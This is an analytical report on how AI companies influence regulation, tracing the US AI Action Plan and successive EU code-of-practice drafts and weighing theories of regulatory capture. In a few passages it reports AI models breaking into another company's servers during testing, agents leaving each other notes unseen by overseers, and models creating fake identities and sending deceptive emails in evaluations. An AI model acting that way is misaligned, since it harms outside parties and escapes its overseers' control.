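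In the year a company gave to a nonprofit or the year after, the nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that the company had also commented on. The increase was from a low base, as only 0.175% of possible company-nonprofit pairs commented on the same rule in a given year. Bertrand and colleagues compared each pair with itself over time, so the result does not simply reflect companies' habit of funding groups they usually agree with. The two sides' comments also became slightly more similar after a gift, by about 6% of a standard deviation.

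Officials also seemed to pay more attention to the company. When a nonprofit the company had recently funded commented on the same rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was 16% of a standard deviation closer to the company's own comment. Among agencies that regularly name commenters, officials cited the company 33% more often. These results barely changed when the economists accounted for the company's spending on lobbying the agency, so ordinary lobbying is less likely to explain them.

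But this is stronger evidence that an agency considered a comment than that the comment influenced the rule. Bertrand and colleagues used the agency's discussion rather than the text of the rules because rules use very different vocabulary from comments and may change by only a word. An agency's discussion could resemble a company's comment because officials accepted the company's argument, or because they took several pages to reject it.

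The economists also considered a more innocent explanation, that companies give money to nonprofits that already agree with them on a particular rule. Even then, officials who don't know about the money may mistake a funded comment for independent support. Rivals that sign a joint text show officials that they are working together, but if they also fund nonprofits that endorse the text, officials need to know about the funding before they treat the endorsements as separate evidence.

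### The AI Action Plan of 2025

In AI policy, the public can rarely see both what developers requested and what the government did. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan is an exception. The White House science office asked for comments in February 2025, with a deadline of March 15, and published the plan on July 23. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented separately, so the plan can be compared with each company's requests, but this case cannot show what a joint submission would have added.

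Many matches between the comments and the plan are weak evidence of influence because officials already held the same views. In the January 2025 order that called for the plan, Trump had made American dominance in AI the goal and told officials to remove policies that stood in its way. If officials were 90% likely to adopt a measure without being asked, a company's request could have raised the chance by at most 10 percentage points.

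A developer's success rate will also overstate its influence if the developer asks for things it expects to get. OpenAI may have tailored its comment in this way. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* reports that when critics complained about the comment's tone, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied that the company had to work out "whatever the hell they're going to be receptive to", meaning the White House. One employee's post is not an official account of how OpenAI wrote its comment.

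The requests in the table come from Just Security's round-up of the comments and from Meyer (2025), *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*. The groups that made them include the developers, the Business Roundtable (an association of chief executives), and several think tanks and advocacy groups.

| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | What the July plan did | Most likely reading |
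|---|---|---|---|
| Faster permits for energy projects | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable and others | Recommended them | Shared prior view |
| A federal center to test models for security risks | Anthropic, OpenAI and the Center for Data Innovation | Gave CAISI the task | Some evidence of joint influence |
| Federal rules that override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google and the Business Roundtable | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some funds | Partial success, with an uncertain cause |
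| Freedom to train models on copyrighted works | OpenAI, Google and others | Did not address it | No visible success |
| Monitoring of AI's economic effects | Anthropic | Told agencies to study effects on jobs | Possible influence |
| Support for open models | The Center for Democracy & Technology and other nonprofits | Encouraged them | Possible influence by groups other than the three developers |

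The match on permits is the weakest evidence of the developers' influence. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on his first day in office, almost two months before the submission deadline, and companies across the economy wanted faster permits. The developers may have helped with details, but officials already wanted more power plants.

Not every match should be attributed to a friendly administration. Bernhagen, Duer and Marshall studied more than 100 policy issues in the EU and found that friendly relations between a Commission department and a lobbyist did little on their own to explain whose position the Commission was closest to, but did make the lobbyist's information more effective. A sympathetic White House may likewise have needed developers to turn a general wish for less regulation into specific measures.

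The request to override state laws might be an example of developers asking for something that Trump's January order had not covered, since that order concerned federal policies. OpenAI proposed that companies receive protection from state rules on frontier models in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. The funding condition in the July plan was much weaker. A researcher who stopped counting in July would record less success than one who also counted Trump's December order to challenge state laws in court. Neither could tell how much of that success the submissions had caused, since some members of Congress also wanted to block state laws.

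The plan omits copyright, possibly because each side stopped officials from adopting the other's position. OpenAI and Google wanted to protect the use of copyrighted works for training, while the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, wanted licensing agreements and clearer disclosure. In a speech on the day of the plan's launch, Trump sided with the developers and said that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they used.

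Cases where the developers disagreed are more useful for measuring influence, because officials could not satisfy everyone. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced AI chips most of them could buy. Meyer found that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in the top tier, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on the second tier, and Google objected to the burden the whole rule put on American cloud companies. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

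That outcome was closest to Google's position and furthest from Anthropic's. It is not strong evidence of Google's influence, because Nvidia had also attacked the rule and the new administration was undoing many of its predecessor's policies. But it is fairly good evidence that Anthropic failed to persuade officials on this point. In a joint comment, the four companies could have agreed on little more than that the rule needed changes, and researchers could not have told which company came closest to getting what it wanted.

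Whether a request counts as granted can depend heavily on when someone checks. Transformer reported that Anthropic wanted export controls to cover Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. The government restricted H20 sales in April 2025, then said in July that it would allow them again. Someone measuring Anthropic's success in June would have counted the request as granted, but the request had failed by the time the plan came out.

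The science office received more than 10,000 comments, enough for a large-scale comparison by software. But the plan does not discuss the comments, so researchers cannot check whether officials cited a company or answered its arguments, as Bertrand and colleagues did for federal rules. They could instead trace distinctive proposals. If only one company suggested an unusual measure, officials had never mentioned it before, and the plan then adopted it in similar words, that match would be stronger evidence of influence than dozens of matches on energy permits.

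The testing center is the best candidate for such a match. In March 2025, the future of the US AI Safety Institute was uncertain. Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee to lead the science office, had told senators he would assess the institute and help decide what to do with it, Transformer reported. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it to give companies a "single, efficient 'front door'" to the federal government, according to Just Security. CAISI, which replaced the institute in June, similarly serves as industry's main point of contact, and the July plan assigned it to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

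The resemblance goes beyond general support for testing, and officials had not publicly settled the question before the comments arrived. However, other groups also wanted to keep the institute. Anthropic wanted to strengthen it, and the Center for Data Innovation wanted to "preserve but refocus" it. Several technology groups had also warned the commerce secretary against cutting the agency that housed it. The evidence is therefore stronger for the combined influence of these groups than for OpenAI's alone. Internal records could settle the matter. A Commerce Department memo from April discussing OpenAI's "front door" would strengthen the case for OpenAI's influence, while a similar plan from February would suggest that the department had the idea first.

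## The European code of practice, draft by draft

Developers commented separately on the American AI Action Plan, but some wrote jointly about the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. In early 2025, while independent experts were drafting the code, these companies sent a seven-page letter of requests, most of them tied to numbered clauses. The experts published three drafts and, in July 2025, a final text, so anyone can check whether the code changed as the companies asked.

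### A voluntary code under a binding law

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of tasks. It places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The Act describes each of these duties only briefly. For example, it requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" without defining "adequate".

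The final version of the code supplies the detail in 40 measures, according to a briefing by the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). They fall into three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is a safety framework in the sense used so far, and it applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

Signing the code is voluntary, but companies must obey the Act either way. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies. Signing makes it easier to show compliance, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

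Unlike developers bargaining over the White House framework, the companies could not avoid a law by accepting the code, because the Act had already passed. A company that didn't sign would still have to comply with the Act as interpreted by the Commission's AI Office. It would gain little by signing a code much stricter than its own reading of the Act. This helps explain why the companies complained so often in their letter that a clause went beyond the Act.

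### The drafters and the provider workshops

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts to chair four working groups. Matthias Samwald led the group on assessing risks, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on company governance. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert jointly led the group on transparency and copyright. The AI Office chose the experts partly because they had no financial interests in the outcome, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

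Almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities and advocacy groups could comment. The first consultation drew 427 submissions, and a survey on the first draft drew 354. The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, give the most detailed account of these workshops, based on interviews with insiders and lobbying papers they obtained. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations could attend only the working group meetings and plenaries. They had to submit questions in advance through an app, where other participants voted on them. During the meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute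 or write comments. Sources told the campaigners that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, although organisers had promised to share them.

Advocacy groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. They got one after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google complained that "other stakeholders" heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they had more chances to discuss clauses directly with the people writing them. The chairs had good reason to meet developers separately, because an expert who has never run a frontier model may not know which tests are feasible, but that doesn't explain why the other participants couldn't see the minutes.

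### What the chairs changed before the joint letter

The second draft, published on December 19, 2024, is unusually useful for tracing influence because the chairs explained many of their changes. Several of these changes favored the companies. The first draft required a developer's report on a model to match the documents the developer used for its own decisions. Some respondents warned that this would lead legal departments to demand strict approval before staff could research dangers. The chairs dropped the requirement and asked only for the reasoning behind a decision to release the model.

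Providers also feared that submitting the report before release would in effect require the AI Office to approve each model. The chairs clarified that the report was due when the model went on the market. After providers said publishing these reports was too burdensome, the chairs let them remove commercially sensitive information of little value to the public.

The chairs refused other requests. Some respondents objected that estimating a model's training compute in advance would be an extra duty. The chairs replied that companies were unlikely to start such expensive training without an estimate.

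External assessment was the hardest issue to compromise on. Some respondents wanted it stricter than in the first draft, and others wanted it entirely voluntary. The chairs limited it to certain cases and let providers disagree with an assessor's conclusions. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* called this probably the most notable change in industry's favour, but found that other parts of the draft had become more prescriptive.

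Requests for clarity had contributed to that. After respondents asked for more concrete safeguards, the chairs specified a level of security for model weights, the trained parameters a model thief would need. After few people objected to outside testing of released models, the chairs spelled out what the testing would involve. The companies later opposed both passages in their letter.

### The joint letter

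The companies marked the letter, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, as confidential. It became public because German law requires lobbyists to file such papers in a register. According to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), Google's German subsidiary sent the letter to Germany's digital ministry on February 25, 2025, two weeks before the third draft came out. The German government mattered because the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, had to approve the code along with the Commission.

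The letter is written on behalf of "the companies endorsing this letter" but does not name them. Google's filing connects Google to it, but there is no public list of the others. The letter also says that it may not express each company's views in full, which could matter a great deal in Anthropic's case. CSIS noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that external testing should be mandatory, while the letter asks for it to be optional. Anthropic therefore either did not endorse the letter or endorsed a weaker position than Amodei's.

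Other papers suggest that companies also shared wording outside the letter. An unsigned paper in the same register, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, contains an almost identical passage on technical documentation. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft had used the same words to oppose a clause on discrimination, and concluded that they had coordinated in detail. If both companies had sent officials the joint letter, that would also explain the match.

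Overall, the companies complained that the draft demanded too much detail and paperwork. On transparency, they wanted to report broad ranges instead of exact figures for a model's size and computing use. On copyright, they wanted to remove measures requiring them to check the legality of training data. On safety, they mainly wanted to make external assessment optional, shorten the list of mandatory risks, delete two measures on protecting model weights, and retest models after important changes instead of every six months.

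Parts of the letter amount to co-drafting, because the companies proposed replacement wording. They wanted to "commit to considering" the AI Office's future guidance on incident reports rather than commit to following it. They also asked for "reasonable efforts" instead of "best efforts" in a copyright measure.

The companies did not always describe the draft accurately. Their letter says it "requires" companies to give outside evaluators white-box access, meaning access to a model's inner workings as well as its answers. The draft asked them to commit to "working towards" such access for more evaluators after weighing the security benefits and drawbacks. The companies also warned that disclosing where they store model weights could help attackers. The relevant clause asked for a register of storage locations, and another clause let companies leave sensitive security details out of public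 documents.

### Six requests from draft to final text

The table follows six subjects from the letter through the later versions. It shows whether the text moved towards the companies' positions, but it does not show whether the letter caused the change.

| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | What the companies asked for | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
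| External assessment before release | Required if a model may add new risk or the developer lacks expertise | "Only optional", and encouraged only if both conditions hold | Still required, and harder to avoid | Required unless the model is as safe as an existing one or no qualified evaluator can be found | Refused |
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the list of risks every signer must assess | Remove it from the list | Moved to "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Not among the four risks that every signer must assess | Granted |
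| Other risks | Signers "commit to considering" a further list | The list should be "clearly labelled as voluntary" | Assess only if reasonably foreseeable and specific to the most capable models | Signers must search for further risks, including to fundamental rights | Largely granted in March, then tightened |
| Serious incidents | Investigate "any suspicion" and report "without undue delay" | Investigate only a "reasonable suspicion" | Duty to report kept | First report due within 2 to 15 days, once a link to the model is known or reasonably likely | Partly granted, but with fixed deadlines |
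| Performance indicators | Dozens, many with numerical targets | Remove or relax some of them | All removed | None | Granted beyond the request |
| Security of model weights | Detailed controls "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark" | Delete two of the measures | Same goal, with more freedom in how to reach it | Goal must cover insiders and non-state attackers; companies may replace listed controls with equivalents | Partly granted |

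**External assessment.** The companies asked to replace "or" with "and" in the conditions for outside assessment. Suppose a developer trains a model that is better at hacking than anything on the market, and also employs a large team of security testers. The second draft required an outside assessment on the basis of the new risk alone, while the companies' version would not even have encouraged one, because the developer had its own experts.

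The companies had practical reasons. Few outside evaluators had the necessary skills, and giving more people access to an unreleased model creates more ways to steal it. But a developer's own testers work for a company that wants to release the model, and their expertise doesn't make up for that lack of independence.

The third draft made it harder for developers to exempt themselves from outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed these changes, but thought the safeguards overall were "considerably diluted" since the first draft. Transformer reported that the trade group DOT Europe called it "unfortunate" that outside assessments were still mandatory. Euronews (2025) quoted another trade group, CCIA, complaining that they were "burdensome".

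The final text kept the requirement with two exemptions, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a suitable existing one, or if it searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. The second exemption could apply often while evaluators are scarce, but it should apply less often as more enter the field. An exemption for companies with enough in-house expertise would have applied more often as the companies grew.

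The second draft named five risks that every signer would have to assess: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination; and loss of human oversight. The companies argued that discrimination depends mainly on how someone uses a model. A bias that is harmless when a model writes poems can be illegal when the model screens job applicants, and the developer may not know about either use. But the second draft pointed out that a model can pass its biases on to many products built on it. Only the developer can fix the problem for all of them at once.

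The third draft removed discrimination from the mandatory list, as Google and Microsoft had asked. Corporate Europe Observatory treated this as a victory for the two companies. However, the companies noted in their letter that the chairs had already raised the idea in an open question on their feedback form, so the change is weaker evidence of the companies' influence than it looks.

The change also set off the strongest opposition to the third draft. In a joint letter (CDT, 2025), advocacy groups objected that the drafters had moved several risks into a voluntary appendix and left basic protections for fundamental rights and children unresolved. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.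 MLex's *AI model providers see EU legislators raise ‘great concern’* reported that the minister who had negotiated the Act for the member states also signed their protest.

The final text did not restore discrimination to the mandatory list, but it strengthened the duty to look for risks outside the list. The German trade body Bitkom criticised this "open-ended risk identification", saying it tightened the rules and would leave European developers unsure of their obligations. The timing suggests that legislators and advocacy groups won back part of what they had lost to the companies in March. If so, they could respond only because the chairs had published the third draft.

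The final code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days to make a first report if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The companies had not asked for deadlines in the letter, and the earlier wording, "without undue delay", had left them more room to argue about when a report was due.

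They did better on what triggers a report. They had wanted to investigate only reasonable suspicions, and under the final text a report is due once a link to the model is at least reasonably likely. They may not have caused this, because the AI Act already uses a similar test for other kinds of AI systems.

The five-day category seems to cover a model that breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's models did with Hugging Face's in July 2026. But that happened during an internal test, and the code's duties are clearest for models already on the EU market.

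**Performance indicators.** The second draft proposed numerical targets for many measures. One was for elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a model so that a test doesn't underestimate it. For the most serious risks, a company would have aimed to spend 75% as much engineering time on elicitation as on its largest project unrelated to safety. If that project took 1,000 hours, a company that automated elicitation and finished in 200 hours would miss the 750-hour target, even if its tests were better.

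The unsigned paper made this objection, and it is a good one. In the more modest joint letter, the companies asked only for some indicators to be removed and one relaxed, but the chairs removed all the indicators in the third draft (LexisNexis, 2025). Some of these were much easier to defend. One measured the share of identified risks for which a company had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. A company can still meet the requirement without that indicator, but the AI Office has one fewer simple way to check.

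**Security.** The second draft used SL3, a level of protection described by the research organisation RAND, to mean defences against well-resourced criminals and insiders, but not governments. It added controls such as encrypting stored weights and limiting who can reach them. The companies called the list too rigid and partly untested, and argued that existing law already protected weights as intellectual property. The second objection is weaker, because the threat of a lawsuit will not stop a thief who cannot be identified or who lives in a country that won't enforce the judgment.

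The chairs partly agreed that the requirements were too rigid. According to Transformer, the third draft gave companies more flexibility in reaching SL3. The final text lets them replace a listed control with another, as long as it achieves the same objective. It still includes the controls for stored weights, including the register of storage locations.

In the letter, the companies also asked to delete a commitment to assess, every six months, whether they were following their own safety frameworks and whether those frameworks were still good enough. As a fallback, in the same paragraph, they asked for the interval to be a year. The final text requires an assessment at least every twelve months. By including the fallback, the companies may have shown the chairs what they would accept.

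On these six subjects, the companies had more success in making the code less detailed than in avoiding scrutiny. They got numerical targets removed and gained more choice of methods, but they still have to admit outside evaluators and report incidents by fixed deadlines. The six subjects are not a random sample of the letter's requests, so the number granted here does not indicate how often its requests succeeded overall. The drafts also don't show how much the joint letter added, since individual companies were asking for many of the same things in workshops and separate papers.

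### Criticism of the process

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also objected to the three outside organisations the Commission had hired to help the AI Office run the process. All three had ties to the companies concerned. The consultancy Wavestone had helped French businesses adopt a Microsoft AI product and received a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. Accenture, which works closely with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought the second contractor, Intellera. The third was the think tank CEPS, whose paying members included all the largest US technology companies.

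Insiders said the contractors organised meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. The contractors did not write the code, but a summary can affect which arguments a busy drafter notices. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest, though they could compromise the contractors' advice. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that in June 2025 the two groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions.

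The least visible changes came after the third draft, when the chairs worked on the final text in private. Participants had sent their last comments at the end of March. In June, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* accused the Commission of giving a few leading US companies privileged access at this stage. If that is right, those companies had another chance to comment when most participants did not. The final text was still stricter than the third draft in some respects, so any late access did not get them everything they wanted.

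Companies could also threaten not to sign the code. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. One advocate told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters had to give the companies enough to get them to sign, because the code would be "a joke" without them. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. A concession in the final text could therefore be a response to the US government as much as to any company's submission.

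The chairs' explanation of the second draft is their best answer to the charge of favouritism. In it, they wrote that they had looked for compromises between providers and civil society, and they described what each side wanted from the external assessments. The campaigners reported that the Commission and the AI Office had not answered their questions by the time of publication.

When the final text came out in July, the Commission presented industry's involvement as an advantage. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, as saying, "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs." Virkkunen was urging companies to sign, but a critic could cite the same sentence as evidence that the companies had been given too much.

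Industry groups had mixed reactions to the final code. Agence Europe reported that CCIA still found it disproportionate and thought the copyright section had become worse, while the Business Software Alliance, which represents companies such as Microsoft and Adobe, saw improvements. Google and Amazon, both members of CCIA, signed the code.

### Who signed

The European Commission has listed more than two dozen full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha from Europe, and Cohere from Canada. Many of the others are small companies that don't build frontier models, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much frontier AI development the code covers.

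Google signed the code reluctantly, writing in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals than earlier ones, but that the Act and the code could still slow European AI. This is consistent with the drafts, in which Google got some of what it had asked for.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter was not the hardest part of the code for every developer to accept. An advocate quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory said that industry had fought the copyright measures much harder than external evaluation.

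Meta refused to sign any of it. On July 18, 2025, its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and called it overreach, according to Brussels Signal's *Unlike Meta, Google signs EU AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta had been invited to the provider workshops, so taking part in the drafting did not commit a company to signing. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed by January 2026 either.

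Meta, which refused to sign the code, still has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods satisfy the Act. But if the Act turns out to require less than the code, Meta can do less than rivals that signed. This is the disadvantage to signers that CCIA warned about.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, gain access to models and order recalls, as set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

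These powers began one day after the White House's deadline for its own framework. By then, the three companies that had edited the American text were subject to an enforceable law in Europe.

The signers can still influence what the code means in practice. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others joined a task force, led by the AI Office, that first met on January 30, 2026. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that it coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. The code's final text leaves much to interpretation, including when one model counts as being as safe as another and when an outside evaluator counts as qualified. A generous reading of either could excuse a developer from external evaluation with no change to the text. Advocacy groups reversed some of their losses in 2025 by comparing published drafts, but they cannot compare versions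 of guidance that officials and companies discuss in private.

The AI Office can also revise the code. The drafters meant it to be reviewed regularly and to serve until European standards bodies agree on formal standards for these models. Developers will then have another chance to ask for what they did not get in 2025, with experience of which measures worked.

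## Whether developers' help informs or captures the rule-maker

The companies that commented on the European code pointed out real mistakes in it, and they also asked the chairs to drop duties they disliked. The disagreement over industry drafting is mostly about whether officials can get such corrections without giving in to such requests.

### The argument for developers' help

The argument runs:

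1. Developers know things about their models that governments do not.
2. Rules that officials write without this knowledge misfire.
3. So developers should help draft the rules.

Developers train their models, read the internal tests and use the models months before anyone else, but they don't know everything about them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI researchers traced the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving each other notes in an internal repository. If nobody at OpenAI understood those notes at the time, the company could not have told officials about the problem.

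Governments can also learn a lot from their own tests. Nolan reported that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July evaluations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities and sent deceptive emails. But the institute had switched off key safeguards for the tests, which it could hardly have done without the developers' cooperation.

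The second premise is truer of some rules than others. In the European code, the clause on matching reports to internal documents could have discouraged research into dangers, and officials might not have noticed this problem without respondents' warnings. A broad duty to prevent serious harm is less risky in this way, because a regulator can work out the details later. The White House framework has no regulator to do this, so mistakes in its wording would do more harm.

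Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. Officials can ask a developer how long a test takes and then choose the deadline themselves. They can also hire people who have worked at the companies. Supporters of co-drafting reply that some mistakes are visible only in the wording. An engineer may notice that "release" would cover every small experiment on users, which an official who had asked only general questions would miss. This is a good reason to show developers a draft, but it doesn't justify excluding other reviewers.

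### The argument that drafting leads to capture

The opposing argument also has three steps:

1. Developers gain from rules that are weak or that keep rivals out.
2. Whoever supplies the facts and the wording shapes the result.
3. So developers' drafting bends the rules towards developers.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of the first premise, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, because politicians need votes and money, and a small industry with a lot at stake can organise to supply them. An industry may seek benefits such as subsidies, barriers to new competitors and restrictions on substitutes.

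Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their business, mainly on short journeys. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits. As Stigler expected, states tended to allow heavier trucks where more farms had them and where the average railroad journey was long, which made trucks less of a threat to the railroads.

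Open-weight models are a cheaper substitute for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, roughly as trucks were for the railroads. If those companies had acquired the White House framework in Stigler's sense, one would expect it to burden open models, but it reportedly exempts them. Stigler's theory can explain the exemption only if the users and sellers of open models, like the farmers in his trucking example, were a rival group with enough political strength to secure it.

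Developers may also want strict rules, because a disaster at one company could bring public anger and harsh laws on all of them. Anthropic, for example, has asked for a federal agency with the power to block dangerous models. But a company can sincerely want a strict rule and still prefer the version that requires what it already does.

On the second premise, law professor Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how companies can gain control by supplying too much information. US agencies must answer significant comments of any length on a binding rule, so a company can send hundreds of pages of technical objections and the agency has to work through them all. Advocacy groups with small staffs drop out because they cannot follow the argument. If three companies each send 400 pages and a group's only analyst can check 40 pages a day, reading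 them takes 30 working days, the whole of a six-week comment period. Wagner also argues that agencies try to avoid these fights by settling a rule's content with industry before proposing it.

Developers have less to gain from overloading the White House with information, because it does not have to answer their comments. The risk there is that officials have too little information. With 60 days to write a framework, they may accept a ready-made clause because nobody has given them another.

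However, developers who supply wording do not always get the rules they want. The European chairs kept the requirement for outside assessments, which the companies had asked them to make optional. Rival companies' influence can also partly cancel out when they want different rules, as developers of open and closed models do, but not when they want the same thing, such as fewer public reports.

The two arguments are compatible, since advice can be both useful and biased. Suppose a framework contains 25 deadlines. Officials working alone typically miss the best number by 10 days, sometimes too long and sometimes too short. Developers know the best number but always shift it by 4 days in their own favour. Each deadline is likely to be better with the developers' help, but the framework as a whole is likely to be more biased. The officials' random errors partly offset each other and typically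 add up to about 50 days in one direction or the other (10 times the square root of 25), while the developers' shifts add up to 100 days, all in their favour.

Officials who knew the size of the bias could correct for it, which is easier when rivals write separately.

### What would count as proof

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that scholars had been too quick to diagnose capture. An industry may benefit from a rule that also serves the public, so the benefit alone proves little. They proposed that anyone alleging capture should do three things:

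- Say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, before judging the policy against it.
- Show that the policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry intended this move and acted in ways that could plausibly have caused it.

Their definition also requires regulation to favour the industry consistently or repeatedly, so a single bad clause does not count as capture. They distinguished strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, in which industry influence makes a rule worse but the rule still does some good.

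This last distinction affects how to respond to a finding of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who rush to regulate AI may expose the public to capture, a danger that is greater where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. But if the likely result is weak capture, the warning supports better safeguards more than having no rules.

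Writers on AI often use the word "capture" more loosely. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites as an example a white paper in which OpenAI suggested that European regulators interpret the rules on high-risk systems narrowly. The white paper is good evidence that OpenAI deliberately tried to influence the rules, but proving capture would also require showing that the rules changed as a result and that the public was worse off for it.

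### Research on capture in AI policy

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked what capture would look like, which companies were seeking influence, and how those companies sought it. The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

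| Channel of influence | Interviews in which it came up, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information officials receive | 9 |
| Deference to the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These figures show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The seventeen experts all study AI policy, so they may share the same suspicions. Still, the ranking is a good reason not to concentrate on marked-up drafts, since a company that has persuaded officials of which problems matter has less need to edit their text.

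Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a complaint of this kind in September 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, she said that talk of existential risk was drawing attention from dangers that already exist, such as military uses of AI. The companies could be talking about existential risk to set the agenda, or because their leaders believe in it, and the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test is hard to apply to a sincere belief.

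Later research has looked at less visible channels of influence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines the assumptions about AI in six Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. A transcript can show that senators and executives shared an assumption, but it is much harder to tell from a transcript who persuaded whom.

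Influence over research is easier to document. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a well-known proposal to base AI policy on scientific evidence, because the proposal did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had business affiliations. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. An official who read the proposal as independent academic advice would have given it too much weight, even if everything in it was correct.

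Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge go further in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), arguing that companies use safety techniques and evaluations partly to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that industry controls. If so, even the technical knowledge cited as a reason to involve developers is not neutral. But a test can suit the company that designed it and still reveal real dangers, so officials have to judge each test on its merits.

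### Testing three features of the White House framework

Applying Carpenter and Moss's standard to the 2026 framework requires a statement of the public interest. A reasonable one is that the government should learn about dangerous capabilities before a model reaches many people, and should burden developers no more than that requires. The June order pursued roughly this aim before the companies saw the July draft. Some people would add that the public should be able to check the results.

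| Reported feature | Did the policy move away from the public interest? | Did companies act to cause the move? |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to run A/B tests | Unknown without the exemption's wording | Yes, according to second-hand reports |
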